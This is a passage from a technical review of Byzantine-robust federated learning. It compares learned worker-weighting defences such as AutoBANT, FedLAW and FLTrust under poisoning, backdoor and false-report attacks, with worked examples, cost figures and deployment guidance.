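| Backdoor | 87.9 | 33.9 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Double attack | 87.5 | 85.5 | 10.0 | 58.0 | 68.3 |
| ALIE | 70.1 | 21.2 | 81.6 | 68.8 | 84.2 |

FedLAW's accuracy hardly changed across the first four attacks, but under ALIE it was 14 points below plain averaging, the best of the twelve methods in that test. FedLAW did worse relative to plain averaging as the share of attackers rose. With 10% and 20% attackers, it was level or slightly better, and with 30% it was slightly worse. With the milder heterogeneity and 40% attackers, FedLAW reached 86.9% accuracy and plain averaging reached 90.2%.

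FedLAW's objective may be the reason. It penalises disagreement between the workers that the server includes, and in the standard form of ALIE the attackers all send the same vector. The server could include 120 workers. If it included all 80 attackers, they would hold about two thirds of the weight, compared with 40% under plain averaging, and FedLAW would strengthen the attack.

Parsa and colleagues describe FedLAW as on a par with the strongest baselines under ALIE on CIFAR-10. An operator would not know the attack in advance, so the lowest accuracy across attacks is a useful summary. On MNIST with these settings, FedLAW's lowest accuracy is 70.1%, despite its weakness under ALIE. The Huber rule is next best, at 54.8%.

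Parsa and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and the exclusion of attackers in the backdoor tests, but not how often the trigger worked. A model with a high score in that row still classifies normal digits well, but it may also respond to the trigger.

### How often FedLAW identifies the attackers

Parsa and colleagues also checked whether the right workers received low weights. They counted a worker as flagged if its weight was at most 0.0001. An equal share among 200 workers would be 0.005, so flagged workers are easy to tell apart from included ones.

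Under the label-flipping, sign-flipping and backdoor attacks, FedLAW often flagged nearly all the attackers, and it usually classified at least 92% of all workers correctly. It was less accurate under the double attack. On CIFAR-10 with 80 attackers and the more uneven data, its recall was 0.899 and its precision 0.848, so it caught about 72 attackers, missed about 8 and wrongly excluded about 13 honest workers.

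On MNIST with 20 attackers and the milder heterogeneity, FedLAW classified 94% of workers correctly under the double attack, but flagging nobody would have been 90% accurate. Its recall was only 0.7 because it missed six attackers, and it also excluded six honest workers. The final model was still 92.6% accurate, so the six missed attackers, which had ordinary weights, did little damage among the 180 included workers.

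These figures depend on the server knowing the number of attackers, which a real server might not know. With 80 attackers, the limit s and the cap together forced FedLAW to flag between 80 and 90 workers, so it had to work out which workers were malicious but not how many. The figures above imply that it flagged about 85.

The detection results cover four of the five attacks but omit ALIE, under which FedLAW did worst. The workers flagged under ALIE would show whether FedLAW had kept the attackers and dropped honest workers.

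### Gaps in the comparisons

Neither paper tests AutoBANT and FedLAW together, and their test setups differ too much to compare the scores directly. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* uses a third setup and compares only fixed rules.

| | BANT methods | FedLAW | Truncated-quadratic rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | 5, 10 or 100 | 200 | 20 or 25 |
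| Attackers | 40% to 80% | 10% to 40% | up to just under half |
| Network for CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | four-layer network | ResNet-20 |
| Trusted data on the server | 100 to 500 examples | none | none |
| Trust-score baselines | FLTrust, RECESS, Zeno | none | none |
| IPM multiplier | −0.5 | not tested | −9 with 5 attackers among 20 |

The comparisons also leave out baselines that matter for learned weights. Parsa and colleagues include no method that uses trusted data, so their results don't show how much accuracy a server loses without such data. Molodtsov and colleagues don't test MeritFed or ByGARS, so it is unclear whether AutoBANT improves on these predecessors.

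Attacks with the same name can also be very different. In Molodtsov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 40% ALIE reduced plain averaging and centred clipping to chance accuracy. In Parsa and colleagues' MNIST tests, plain averaging was the most accurate method under 40% ALIE, and centred clipping was nearly as accurate. The dataset and model may explain part of this difference, but the size of the shift that the attackers add to each parameter probably matters more.

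Settings can matter just as much for the defences. The truncated-quadratic paper proves that centred clipping and the Huber rule are equivalent, because clipping is one way of minimising the Huber loss. With the same radius and enough repetitions, both should give the same answer. Yet on MNIST under 40% sign flipping, Parsa and colleagues measured 10.0% accuracy for one and 55.4% for the other. The gap must come from settings such as the radius, the starting point or the number of repetitions. In both papers, the people who proposed the new method also chose these settings for its competitors.

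Fixed rules are also improving. The truncated-quadratic rule repeatedly moves its estimate towards the updates within a set radius and ignores all others. It needs neither trusted data nor a second exchange of messages. On MNIST with 7 attackers among 20 workers, its lowest accuracy over six attacks was 91.5%, compared with 65.0% for the next best rule, an altered Krum. FedLAW's lead over Bulyan and the Huber rule therefore does not show that learning the weights beats the best current fixed rule.

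That paper also includes two tests that would be useful for learned weights. In the first, six or twelve attackers among 25 workers use six different attacks at the same time, whereas FedLAW's double attack mixes only two. In the second, the server assumes the largest number of attackers the rule could tolerate instead of the true number. The truncated-quadratic rule did about as well as it had with the true number, while Krum and the trimmed mean lost accuracy under some attacks. FedLAW's main results all assume the true number.

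Shared software could remove some of these differences. *ByzFL* (2025) describes a library in which researchers can combine robust rules, preparatory steps such as bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing, and various attacks. Running AutoBANT, FedLAW and the newer fixed rules there would at least test them against the same attacks.

A fair comparison would also need to include a model trained only on the server's trial data. Without it, we can't tell how much of AutoBANT's accuracy when most workers are hostile comes from the honest workers and how much the server could have achieved by itself.

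## How attackers can exploit the weighting step

When a defence adjusts its weights during training, attackers can target the information the server uses to calculate those weights, as well as the model itself. With FLTrust, BANT and AutoBANT, the server does all the calculations on its own trial data, so a worker can influence its weight only through the update it sends. In FedLAW, each worker sends an update, and then a second update and a loss at the trial point. A Byzantine worker can choose all three freely, and Parsa and colleagues allow for this in their threat model.

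### Reporting a false loss

In the first round of FedLAW in the four-worker example, the server dropped worker 4 because its h, the number by which the server ranks workers, was only 0.015. Workers 1 and 2 had 0.093. Worker 4 had truthfully reported a loss of 0.330. A lower reported loss raises h, and worker 4 overtakes workers 1 and 2 once it reports less than

0.455 − γ (0.281 + 0.281) = 0.174

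where 0.455 is the loss of workers 1 and 2, and the bracket is the gap between their inner product and worker 4's. The honest losses range from 0.049 to 0.455, so a report of 0.174 is not conspicuous.

Suppose worker 4 reports 0.15. The server keeps workers 3 and 4 and one of the other two, say worker 1. Worker 4 gets a weight of 0.285, and the trial loss falls to 0.403 instead of 0.187.

Parsa and colleagues suggest that the server first filter out unusually low losses, for example by comparing each report's distance from the median report with the median of those distances. Here the median report is 0.303 and the median distance is 0.153. Worker 4's report is exactly that far from the median, while honest worker 3's is 1.7 times as far. A filter strict enough to catch worker 4 would also remove worker 3.

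### Whether the lie is found out later

Besides the filter, Parsa and colleagues use clipping and the weight cap to limit what a dishonest worker can do. They concede that a small lie can still win an attacker extra weight for a round, but argue that this weight exposes the attacker's misalignment in later rounds.

In the example, the opposite happens if worker 4 keeps flipping its sign and reports a loss one standard deviation below the honest mean in every round (0.128 in the first round). With a cap of ½, its weight rises from 0.293 to 0.299, 0.348, 0.414 and finally 0.5. By the fifth round, the weighted average of the updates points in the attacker's direction, so its inner product with worker 4's update is positive and its inner product with honest worker 1's update is negative. From then on, the model moves away from the honest optimum by 0.125 per round.

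The tightest cap, ⅓, limits the damage, and the model settles at (0.5, 0.5) with a trial loss of 0.25, compared with 0.014 for the honest average. However, a single false report is enough to cause this damage. Once the server has dropped worker 2, worker 2 starts the next round behind worker 4 by a third of the total weight, and worker 4 keeps its place even if it reports its loss truthfully from then on.

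Parsa and colleagues got a better result when they tested a similar attack on MNIST, with very uneven data and 80 attackers among 200 workers. Each attacker reversed its gradient, added a little random noise, and reported the honest mean loss minus ρ standard deviations. With ρ = 0, the attackers' average weight fell from 0.005 to almost zero by about round 22. Reporting lower losses, with ρ = 0.3 or ρ = 1, only delayed this drop until about round 28.

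The two results probably differ because an attacker can only lie safely within the spread of honest losses. That spread is 0.19 in the example, but the average deviation was only about 0.04 in the MNIST backdoor test mentioned earlier, so a lie of one standard deviation gains little there. The attack also combined false losses with almost exactly reversed gradients, which FedLAW's gradient term is best at detecting. A harder test would use data on which honest losses vary widely, or updates that are only partly misaligned.

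The paper does not test ρ above 1, arguing that a simple filter would catch losses 1.5 or 2 standard deviations below the mean. But in the example, honest worker 3's loss is already 1.4 standard deviations below the mean.

Other defences that rely on what workers report have the same weakness. In *SLVR* (2025), workers test one another's models on their private validation data. When discussing adaptive attacks, *SLVR* notes that malicious workers can support each other to be included in the aggregate.

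### Which steps are proved

The cap and clipping limit each attacker's influence by construction, and Parsa and colleagues prove that the projection keeps the workers with the largest h. They do not prove that a lying attacker's h must fall. Their argument for this assumes that an effective attack must be misaligned with the honest average, and that the combined update still points roughly in the honest direction. They cite their Theorem 2 for the second assumption, but that theorem assumes true losses and exactly optimal weights.

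Their Theorem 8 does cover false losses. It adds a term to the error bound for attackers that report a loss of zero, so the squared bound is at least

2b² m / ((n − b) γ)

where b is the number of attackers and m is the honest workers' average loss. The theorem guarantees a useful direction only if the bound is shorter than the honest average gradient. For non-negative L-smooth losses, that gradient's squared length is at most 2Lm, and the theorem requires γ ≤ 1/L. Together these conditions give

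b² < n − b

With 200 workers, the guarantee can therefore hold against at most 13 attackers, no matter how similar the honest workers' data are. The main experiments used 20 to 80 attackers.

### Updates close to the honest direction

Parsa and colleagues argue that attackers that align with the honest average are too weak to matter, partly because each worker's weight is capped and there are usually far more workers than attackers. But in their tests with 40% attackers, the cap lets the attackers hold up to about two thirds of the total weight.

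FedLAW can even favour such attackers. Suppose all weights are equal, the losses are equal, and γ is so small that the second updates match the first. Let ḡ be the honest average, and let every attacker send ḡ + d, where d is a shared shift at right angles to ḡ. If q is the attackers' share of the workers, the average of all the updates is ḡ + qd. The inner products with this average are

- for an attacker: ‖ḡ‖² + q‖d‖²
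- for honest workers, on average: ‖ḡ‖²

The attackers therefore rank above the average honest worker, and a longer shift raises their rank further. Clipping does not prevent this if the shift is at most the typical distance between an honest update and ḡ, because no attacker's update is then longer than the longest honest one.

The results on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, are consistent with this. These are the accuracies in percent under ALIE with the milder heterogeneity:

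| Share of attackers | FedLAW | Plain average | Centred clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40.9 | 43.1 | 42.4 |
| 20% | 36.9 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| 30% | 20.3 | 28.3 | 23.1 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 |

FedLAW scores below plain averaging in every row. When 40% of workers flip labels instead of using ALIE, FedLAW reaches 37.5%, so ALIE does far more damage here, even though its updates look more like those of honest workers.

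Noise in honest gradients is enough to hide an attack, even when all workers have the same data. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) explains that if honest gradients typically differ from the true gradient by σ, attackers who make up a fraction δ of the workers can add a bias of order σ√δ in every round without standing out. Larger batches reduce σ, but reducing it enough would require a batch size proportional to the number of training rounds T, so each worker would compute on the order of T² gradients.

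### Adaptive attacks on trust scores

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. Cao and colleagues built one against FLTrust in 2020 from an earlier framework, which searches for the updates that push a given aggregation rule's result furthest in the wrong direction. Even with 60% of workers colluding in the attack, FLTrust's error rate on evenly divided MNIST was 4%, the same as that of plain averaging without an attack. A Krum-specific attack from the same framework raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

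The example suggests why FLTrust is hard to exploit. The most harmful update that worker 4 can send in the first round is about 63 degrees off the server's gradient, which cuts its score to 0.45. This update slows training in that round but cannot reverse it, since the trial loss still falls to 0.163, compared with 0.143 when worker 4 flips the sign of its update and gets no weight.

More recent test results for FLTrust are mostly favourable. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tests an attack in which malicious workers act independently, without seeing other workers' updates or knowing the defence. With 20% attackers, the stronger version reduced FLTrust's accuracy by 1.8 to 8.8 percentage points across eight test settings. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 7 points with FLTrust, 12 with the median, and 79 with FLAME, a defence that uses no trusted data. The largest drop for FLTrust under any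 attack in the comparison was about 12 points.

Mouri and colleagues show that FLTrust withstands several newer general-purpose attacks, but they report no result for it under the one attack in their comparison that targets a specific aggregation rule. Their results therefore do not update the adaptive test from 2020.

*FLARE* (2025), which proposes a competing reputation system, reports that FLTrust identifies attackers poorly under ALIE. FLARE's F1 score for detecting them was about 25% to 30% higher than the best alternative's.

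### Behaving well before attacking

If the server carries weights or scores over from earlier rounds, an attacker can earn influence in those rounds and use it to attack later. BANT's momentum allows this, and its indicator only partly corrects the problem, while FedLAW has no such indicator.

Suppose worker 4 in the example sends its true gradient in the first round. FedLAW, with s = 3 and a cap of ½, still has to drop a worker. It drops worker 1 or 2, say worker 2, and gives worker 4 a weight of 0.346. In the second round, worker 4 starts flipping the sign of its gradient but still reports its loss truthfully. Its weight falls only to 0.326, and the trial loss rises from 0.178 to 0.186. In the third round, its weight is still 0.305. If worker 4 had flipped the sign from the start, the server would have excluded it immediately.

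Parsa and colleagues don't consider an attacker that waits, because their analysis of strategic attacks begins in a round when all workers have equal weights. If the server uses s = n − b, it drops b workers in every round, even when all of them are honest. An attacker that waits can therefore start its attack with a positive weight while some honest workers have none. With 200 workers, each weight is small, so this initial advantage should be easier to overcome, but their mimic experiment doesn't test a delayed attack.

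AutoBANT avoids this problem if the server starts each search from equal weights, but then the server can't use earlier rounds to recognise a steady attacker whose updates look harmless individually.

How many past rounds a method should use depends on how often the set of attackers changes. Dorfman and colleagues compare methods by the number of past rounds that affect the current one. For T = 10,000 training rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this number is about 100 for worker momentum and about 316 for a filtering method called SafeguardSGD. A worker that stops attacking can keep distorting the average for that many rounds. Dorfman and colleagues' own method uses a history that grows only with the logarithm of T. It nearly matches the convergence rate for a fixed set of attackers if the set changes in no more than about √T rounds, or 100 here.

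Designers of reputation systems also have to choose how quickly a worker can regain lost reputation. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) multiplies the reputation of every participant in a bad round by a factor below 1, and raises it by a factor slightly above 1 after a good round. If a bad round halves a worker's reputation and a good one raises it by 10%, eight good rounds are enough to recover from one attack. Honest workers in the same round as an attacker lose reputation too, so an attacker can lower theirs by accepting a loss of its own. *FLARE* instead makes old reputation decay, so that a short spell of good behaviour does not restore trust.

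Memory is still useful when the server samples only a few workers per round. *DROP* (2025) points out that attackers can then outnumber honest workers by chance. If 30% of a large population is malicious, attackers form a majority in 16% of rounds with five sampled workers, but in less than 0.1% of rounds with 50. *DROP* uses reputations from other rounds to correct for this.

### Harm that trial data cannot reveal

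AutoBANT's guarantee covers only the trial loss, so an attacker can lower that loss and do damage elsewhere.

We can see how by adding a third parameter z to the example. Each honest worker's loss gains a term ½z², but the trial loss does not change, because the trial data contain no examples that z affects. Worker 4 sends (−2, 0, −10). Its first two coordinates lead exactly to the trial optimum, and its third moves z away from 0, the value that minimizes the honest workers' losses.

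| Method | Weight of worker 4 | z after one round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoBANT, exact weights | 1 | 5 |
| BANT, β = 1 | 0.356 | 1.78 |
| Zeno, b = 1 | 0.333 | 1.67 |
| FLTrust | 0.066, after rescaling | 0.03 |
| Grad-BANT | 0 | 0 |

AutoBANT does worst because it optimises the trial loss most thoroughly. The trial loss falls to zero, while the change in z adds 12.5 to each honest worker's loss. FLTrust and Grad-BANT do better because they use the whole update. The hidden component lowers worker 4's cosine similarity in FLTrust and adds to the length penalty in Grad-BANT.

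Clipping would only partly protect AutoBANT. If worker 4 sends (−1.1, 0, −0.2), its update has the same length as the longest honest update. The worker still gets all the weight in the first round, and z moves by 0.1.

Backdoors exploit the same gap because clean trial data contain only regular data, on which a backdoored model stays accurate, as *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) notes. In the scaling attack that Cao and colleagues tested, malicious workers train on examples with a trigger, then multiply their updates by a large factor so that averaging does not dilute the backdoor. FLTrust's rescaling undoes the multiplication, but the backdoor can survive in an update of ordinary length, as it did in the network-intrusion tests described earlier.

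Molodtsov and colleagues include no backdoor among their five attacks, so their results do not show whether BANT or AutoBANT would stop one.

FedLAW has no trial data, but it can detect a backdoor from the workers' reports. In Parsa and colleagues' tests, it flagged every backdoor attacker on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at all four attack rates and both levels of heterogeneity. They explain that poisoned data give the attacker a higher loss and a gradient that conflicts with the honest ones. But an attacker could hide its higher loss by training on poisoned data and reporting its loss on clean data. Their mimic experiment did not test this attack, because it combined false losses only with reversed gradients.

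## Cost, tuning and deployment

All the methods for weighting workers add work to each round. The amount depends on the number of workers n, the number of model parameters d and, for AutoBANT and MeritFed, the number of solver steps K.

### Work and memory per round

BANT evaluates the trial loss n + 1 times, once at the current model and once for each worker's update. AutoBANT and MeritFed compute one trial gradient and n inner products in every solver step. FedLAW's main overhead is its second exchange with the workers.

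In the CIFAR-10 tests, BANT had ten workers and 500 trial images, so it ran the network on 11 × 500 = 5,500 images per round. AutoBANT took 75 solver steps, apparently on batches of 32, for a total of 2,400 images. Computing a gradient takes about three times as much work as computing a loss, so this equals roughly 7,200 loss evaluations. BANT's computation grows with the number of workers, while only the inner products grow for AutoBANT, so BANT would need more than AutoBANT above about 13 workers. However, BANT can test each update as it arrives, while AutoBANT has to wait for the slowest worker before it starts.

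AutoBANT and MeritFed use all the updates in every solver step, so with n workers and d model parameters the server must store n × d numbers. At four bytes per number, ten workers training a billion-parameter model require 40 GB in total. Tupitsa and colleagues consider this no problem for a modern server, but 200 workers would require 800 GB.

BANT can manage with far less. Its combined update is a mixture of two sums over the updates that lower the trial loss:

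Σ w_i g_i = (1 − β) Σ w_i,old g_i + (β / Σ θ_i) Σ θ_i g_i

where θ_i is the drop in trial loss. The server can add each update to both sums as soon as it has tested it, and then delete it.

Parsa and colleagues count two full sets of updates for FedLAW, one from each exchange. The second set is avoidable, because the weight formula uses only the weighted sum of those updates, and the server already knows the weights when they arrive.

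| Method | Extra server work per round | Exchanges | Updates or sums to store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | none | 1 | 1 |
| FLTrust | one training run on server data, n cosines | 1 | 2 |
| BANT | n + 1 trial-loss evaluations | 1 | 2 |
| AutoBANT, MeritFed | K trial gradients, K × n inner products | 1 | n |
| FedLAW | n inner products, one projection | 2 | n + 1 |

MeritFed has a version that keeps the trial data on the target worker, which reports only losses. This adds network traffic, because each solver step needs the loss at two trial points and the server has to send a full model for each. For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, ten steps would mean sending the target 20 models, or nearly 900 MB, in every round.

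### Measured round times

Molodtsov and colleagues simulated all the workers on one machine with one graphics processor. These are their average times per round without an attack, in seconds:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 workers | Heart recordings, 5 workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging with Adam | 17.8 | 41.1 |
| BANT | 29.3 | 46.2 |
| SimBANT | 33.4 | 55.5 |
| Zeno | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| AutoBANT | 49.3 | 62.1 |
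| FLTrust | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| RECESS | 65.9 | 86.6 |

BANT lengthens a round by 65% on CIFAR-10 but by only 12% on the heart recordings, where the workers have more training to do and the server has only 100 trial examples. AutoBANT lengthens a round by 177% and 51%, respectively.

These figures reflect one implementation more than the methods themselves. In the CIFAR-10 test, each worker trains on 5,000 images, which takes at most 17.8 seconds, the time if all ten simulated workers run at once. At that speed, FLTrust's training run on 500 images should add about 2 seconds but adds 40, BANT's evaluations should add 7 but add 12, and AutoBANT's solver should add 9 but adds 31. Most of FLTrust's extra time must come from something other than the arithmetic, such as loading data or copying models, and a better implementation might put it near the top of the table.

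The simulation also leaves out the network. For phones on slow connections, sending the updates may take longer than anything the server does.

### Limiting FedLAW's second exchange

FedLAW's second exchange doubles a round's communication and roughly doubles the workers' local training.

Parsa and colleagues limit this by learning the weights only in the first 20 rounds and keeping them fixed afterwards. Training then takes 220 exchanges instead of 200 on MNIST, and 420 instead of 400 on CIFAR-10. They also compared methods on CIFAR-10 at an equal number of exchanges. FedLAW used two exchanges in every round, so it made half as many model updates, but it still reached a higher accuracy under the two attacks shown, a backdoor and sign flipping.

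The 20-round limit relies on the assumption that attacks start early, so an attacker that knows the limit can wait until it has passed. In the four-worker example, FedLAW gave worker 4 a weight of 0.346 when it behaved honestly in the first round. If the server fixed the weights at that point and worker 4 then started flipping the sign of its updates, the model would settle at (0.398, 0.462), with a trial loss of 0.288, compared with 0.014 for the honest average. In a large federation, attackers who held 40% of the weight when the server fixed it could flip their signs and cut the combined update to about a fifth of its length, and with more than half the weight they would reverse it.

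Parsa and colleagues suggest refreshing the weights from time to time to handle late attacks or changing data. Each refresh requires one more exchange, and the attackers can act freely between refreshes.

### Solver steps and the size of the trial set

AutoBANT is the most sensitive of the three BANT methods to its settings. Molodtsov and colleagues varied the number of mirror descent steps on CIFAR-10 with 40% of workers using ALIE:

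| Solver steps | Passes over 500 trial images | Final accuracy | Reported time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1 | 0.565 | 18.4 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.686 | 27.6 |
| 45 | 3 | 0.744 | 37.6 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.833 | 50.4 |
| 75 | 5 | 0.715 | 67.3 |

The pass counts in the second column are inferred. The paper lists "5 mirror epochs" for its main experiments in one place and 75 steps in another. The two agree if the solver uses the training batch size of 32, because 500 images then make 15 full batches and five passes take 75 steps.

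They attribute the fall at 75 steps to overfitting, with the solver giving one worker most of the weight. This danger is plausible because the solver repeatedly uses the same 500 images, and the worker whose noisy update happens to fit them best gains weight each time. If one worker ends up with all of the weight, averaging no longer reduces the noise in its update.

The fall between 60 and 75 steps is less certain than its explanation, because the 0.882 in the main results also came from 75 steps. The two 75-step runs have the same stated settings but differ by 0.167, which is more than the 0.118 fall. Nobody has explained the difference. The runs may have used different random seeds or smoothed the weights differently, or one may have ended during a temporary dip. The rise from 0.565 to 0.833 is larger and steady over four settings, so it's safer to conclude that 15 or 30 steps are too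 few than that 75 are too many.

The times are also hard to interpret because the last equals AutoBANT's time for a whole round under ALIE, but the first is shorter than the 30.7 seconds a round of plain averaging took under the same attack.

The solver's step size η matters as much as the number of steps. In the four-worker example, ten steps with η = 1 brought the trial loss to 0.138, and a single step with η = 10 would bring it to 0.133. The right value depends on the task, because the exponent in mirror descent grows with the lengths of the gradients. Tupitsa and colleagues used η = 0.01 for images, 0.1 for text and between 3.5 and 12.5 for estimating a mean.

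To see how much trusted data the server needs, Molodtsov and colleagues varied the trial set from 100 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. BANT and SimBANT worked with as few as 100. AutoBANT failed completely at 100, was unstable up to 200 and worked from 250 upwards. They call the effect of trial-set size minor, which is true for BANT but not for AutoBANT.

The solver may cause part of AutoBANT's trouble, since it took only 15 steps on 100 images if the experiments used five passes throughout. But AutoBANT still reached 0.565 with 15 steps on 500 images, so the small sample probably also does harm. By the same arithmetic, AutoBANT probably took only five to ten steps per round on the heart recordings, where the server had 100 examples and the batch size was 64. That could have contributed to its failures on atrial fibrillation, although it withstood 80% IPM there with the same settings.

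### Smoothing the weights over rounds

To make the weights less unstable, Molodtsov and colleagues mix each round's solution with the previous round's weights. If the solver gives a worker 0.9 and its previous weight was 0.1, an equal mixture gives it 0.5, so a lucky batch has less effect.

Smoothing the weights this way restores the memory of earlier rounds that AutoBANT was designed to avoid. Without BANT's indicator, the server applies an attacker's update with whatever weight the attacker still has. In the four-worker example, mixing the exact solution (½, ½, 0, 0) equally with the starting weights gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125), and the trial loss after the round is 0.215 instead of 0.125. Worker 4's weight then halves every round if it keeps attacking, but a worker that alternates between honest and harmful updates would keep some of its weight. A server could add BANT's indicator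 to the smoothed weights, which would require n + 1 more evaluations.

In *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks*, an article from MBZUAI, the university of one of the co-authors, Molodtsov calls BANT "really good in practice" and describes AutoBANT as less stable but better in theory. The tuning results support his claim about stability.

### Guessing the number of attackers

FedLAW's limit s on the number of included workers and its cap u on each weight both depend on a guess at the number of attackers. Parsa and colleagues set u to 1/(s − 10), which doesn't work when s is 10 or less. A small group of hospitals would have an s in that range, so it would need another way to choose the cap.

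They tested how accuracy depends on the weight step size η but not on s or u. The four-worker example suggests that mistakes in s are not equally costly in both directions. With u = ½ and η = 0.5 as before:

- If s = 2, one too low, the server keeps worker 3 and either worker 1 or worker 2. The trial loss settles at 0.063. This is worse than the 0.014 of the honest average, but training succeeds.
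- If s = 4, one too high, worker 4 keeps a weight of 0.149 after the first round and 0.107 after the second. Then its weight starts to rise. The gradients shrink as the model improves, so the misalignment of its update counts for less, while its loss stays 0.125 below those of workers 1 and 2. In the twelfth round its weight reaches the cap, and from then on the model moves away from the optimum.

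They advise lowering s gradually from n when the number of attackers is unknown. In the example, this works only if the server lowers s from 4 to 3 by the fourth round, when it drops worker 4; if it waits until the fifth, it drops an honest worker instead. An operator who has to guess s would do better to set it too low, just as Zeno's operator should overestimate the number of attackers.

FedLAW is less sensitive to η. With 40% of workers flipping labels on MNIST, its average accuracy was 86% to 88% for η from 0.0006 to 0.01. With smaller η, it was 82% to 85% and varied more from run to run.

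Parsa and colleagues chose these settings by training with each candidate value and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set containing 10% of the data. They suggest choosing s and u the same way. A server that can do this has trusted data, which it could also use for BANT. FedLAW needs no trusted data during training, but nobody has shown how to tune it without such data.

### Finding suitable trial data

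The number of trial examples can be misleading when the condition is rare. If the 100 public recordings on the server had the same share of atrial fibrillation as the test recordings, only about seven showed it. Molodtsov and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in the training loss to balance the two classes. If the trial loss did the same, those seven recordings would have supplied about half of it. An operator who can choose the trial examples should therefore include many more of the rare class than a random sample would.

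A larger sample doesn't help if the data come from the wrong source, and the trial loss will not reveal the mismatch. A better warning sign is when the weight of a worker the operator has good reason to trust stays near zero.

### Missing workers, local steps and Adam

Phones go offline, and a server with thousands of workers usually contacts only a few in each round. BANT and AutoBANT can handle this by weighting only the workers that take part. Molodtsov and colleagues extend their theory to this case by replacing G in the bounds with the smallest number of honest workers in any round.

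Each round must include at least one honest update. If 60% of a large population is malicious and the server samples five workers, all five are malicious in 8% of rounds, or about 16 rounds out of 200. The server can avoid such rounds by always including an update computed on its own data.

FedLAW is less suited to sampling workers each round. It is meant for a moderate number of institutions that take part in every round, and each has to stay online for both exchanges. It also needs a value of s that suits the workers present. If the server samples 20 workers from a group of 200 with 80 attackers, the sample will contain eight attackers on average, but more than eight in about 40% of rounds. In nearly a quarter of rounds, attackers will make up at least half of the sample.

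Taking several local training steps per round saves communication but makes the workers' updates less alike. In the example, a worker that takes many steps reaches its own optimum a_i and sends the full displacement to it. With the weights (½, ½, 0, 0), the model would reach the trial optimum (1, 0) in a single round. But worker 3 would send the displacement to (0.5, 0), and if the workers' data differ more sharply, their separate optima may have no useful average. The theory for BANT and AutoBANT with local steps includes an error term that grows with the number of steps between exchanges. Workers made one pass over their data per round in the BANT experiments and three in FedLAW's.

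The Adam-style versions of BANT and AutoBANT also require the server to store two running averages per parameter. Tupitsa and colleagues leave Adam-style versions of MeritFed to future work.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

A worker's update can reveal its training data. Secure aggregation protects workers by letting the server learn only the sum of their updates, for example by having each worker add random numbers that cancel in the sum. A server that uses secure aggregation cannot run BANT, AutoBANT or FedLAW in their normal form, because all three examine each worker's update.

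An AutoBANT server could recover every worker's update even if it received only weighted sums. For each sum, the server would announce trial weights and the workers would multiply their updates by them. Each solver step would use new weights on the same updates, so after n independent sets of weights, the server would have n equations for n unknown updates and could solve them.

Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, run the defence itself under encryption-like protection. They replace the server with a committee of randomly chosen workers:

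1. Each worker computes its update and does as much of the preparation as possible itself, because calculations by the committee are expensive.
2. It splits the result into shares, one for each committee member, which reveal nothing separately.
3. It proves to the committee that the shares are well formed, without revealing the update.
4. The committee applies the robust rule to the shares and publishes only the result.

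They adapted the robust rules FLTrust, centred clipping and RSA. Aggregation with RSA took about 46 seconds of processor time per round for 1,000 workers and 100,000 parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 110 times as many parameters, so if the time grew in proportion, each round of aggregation would take nearly an hour and a half.

The committee needs an honest majority, which a random committee will have only if most workers are honest. FLTrust therefore loses its main advantage over fixed rules here. Adapting AutoBANT would require much more computation, because the committee would have to compute a neural network's gradient under the same protection in every solver step.

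A compromise with less overhead would be to use secure aggregation within small groups and learn one weight per group. The server would then see only group totals, but a single attacker could spoil its whole group's contribution.

### Matching methods to conditions

| Conditions | Method to try first | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative trusted data, at least 250 examples, attackers possibly in the majority | AutoBANT with smoothed weights | Check that no single worker dominates |
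| About 100 trusted examples | BANT | Make sure the rare classes are well represented |
| A model for one participant, who has validation data | MeritFed | Other workers' needs do not count |
| No trusted data during training, honest majority, the same few institutions in every round | FedLAW | Set s low, clip the updates and keep refreshing the weights |
| No trusted data, honest majority, changing workers or an unknown number of attackers | A recent fixed rule, such as the truncated-quadratic rule | Workers with rare data may lose influence |
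| Trusted data but slow connections | BANT, or Grad-BANT with compressed updates | Grad-BANT needs an estimate of the loss's smoothness |
| Secure aggregation required, honest majority | FLTrust or centred clipping run by a committee | Practical only for small models so far |
| Neither trusted data nor an honest majority | None | No rule can tell which camp is honest |
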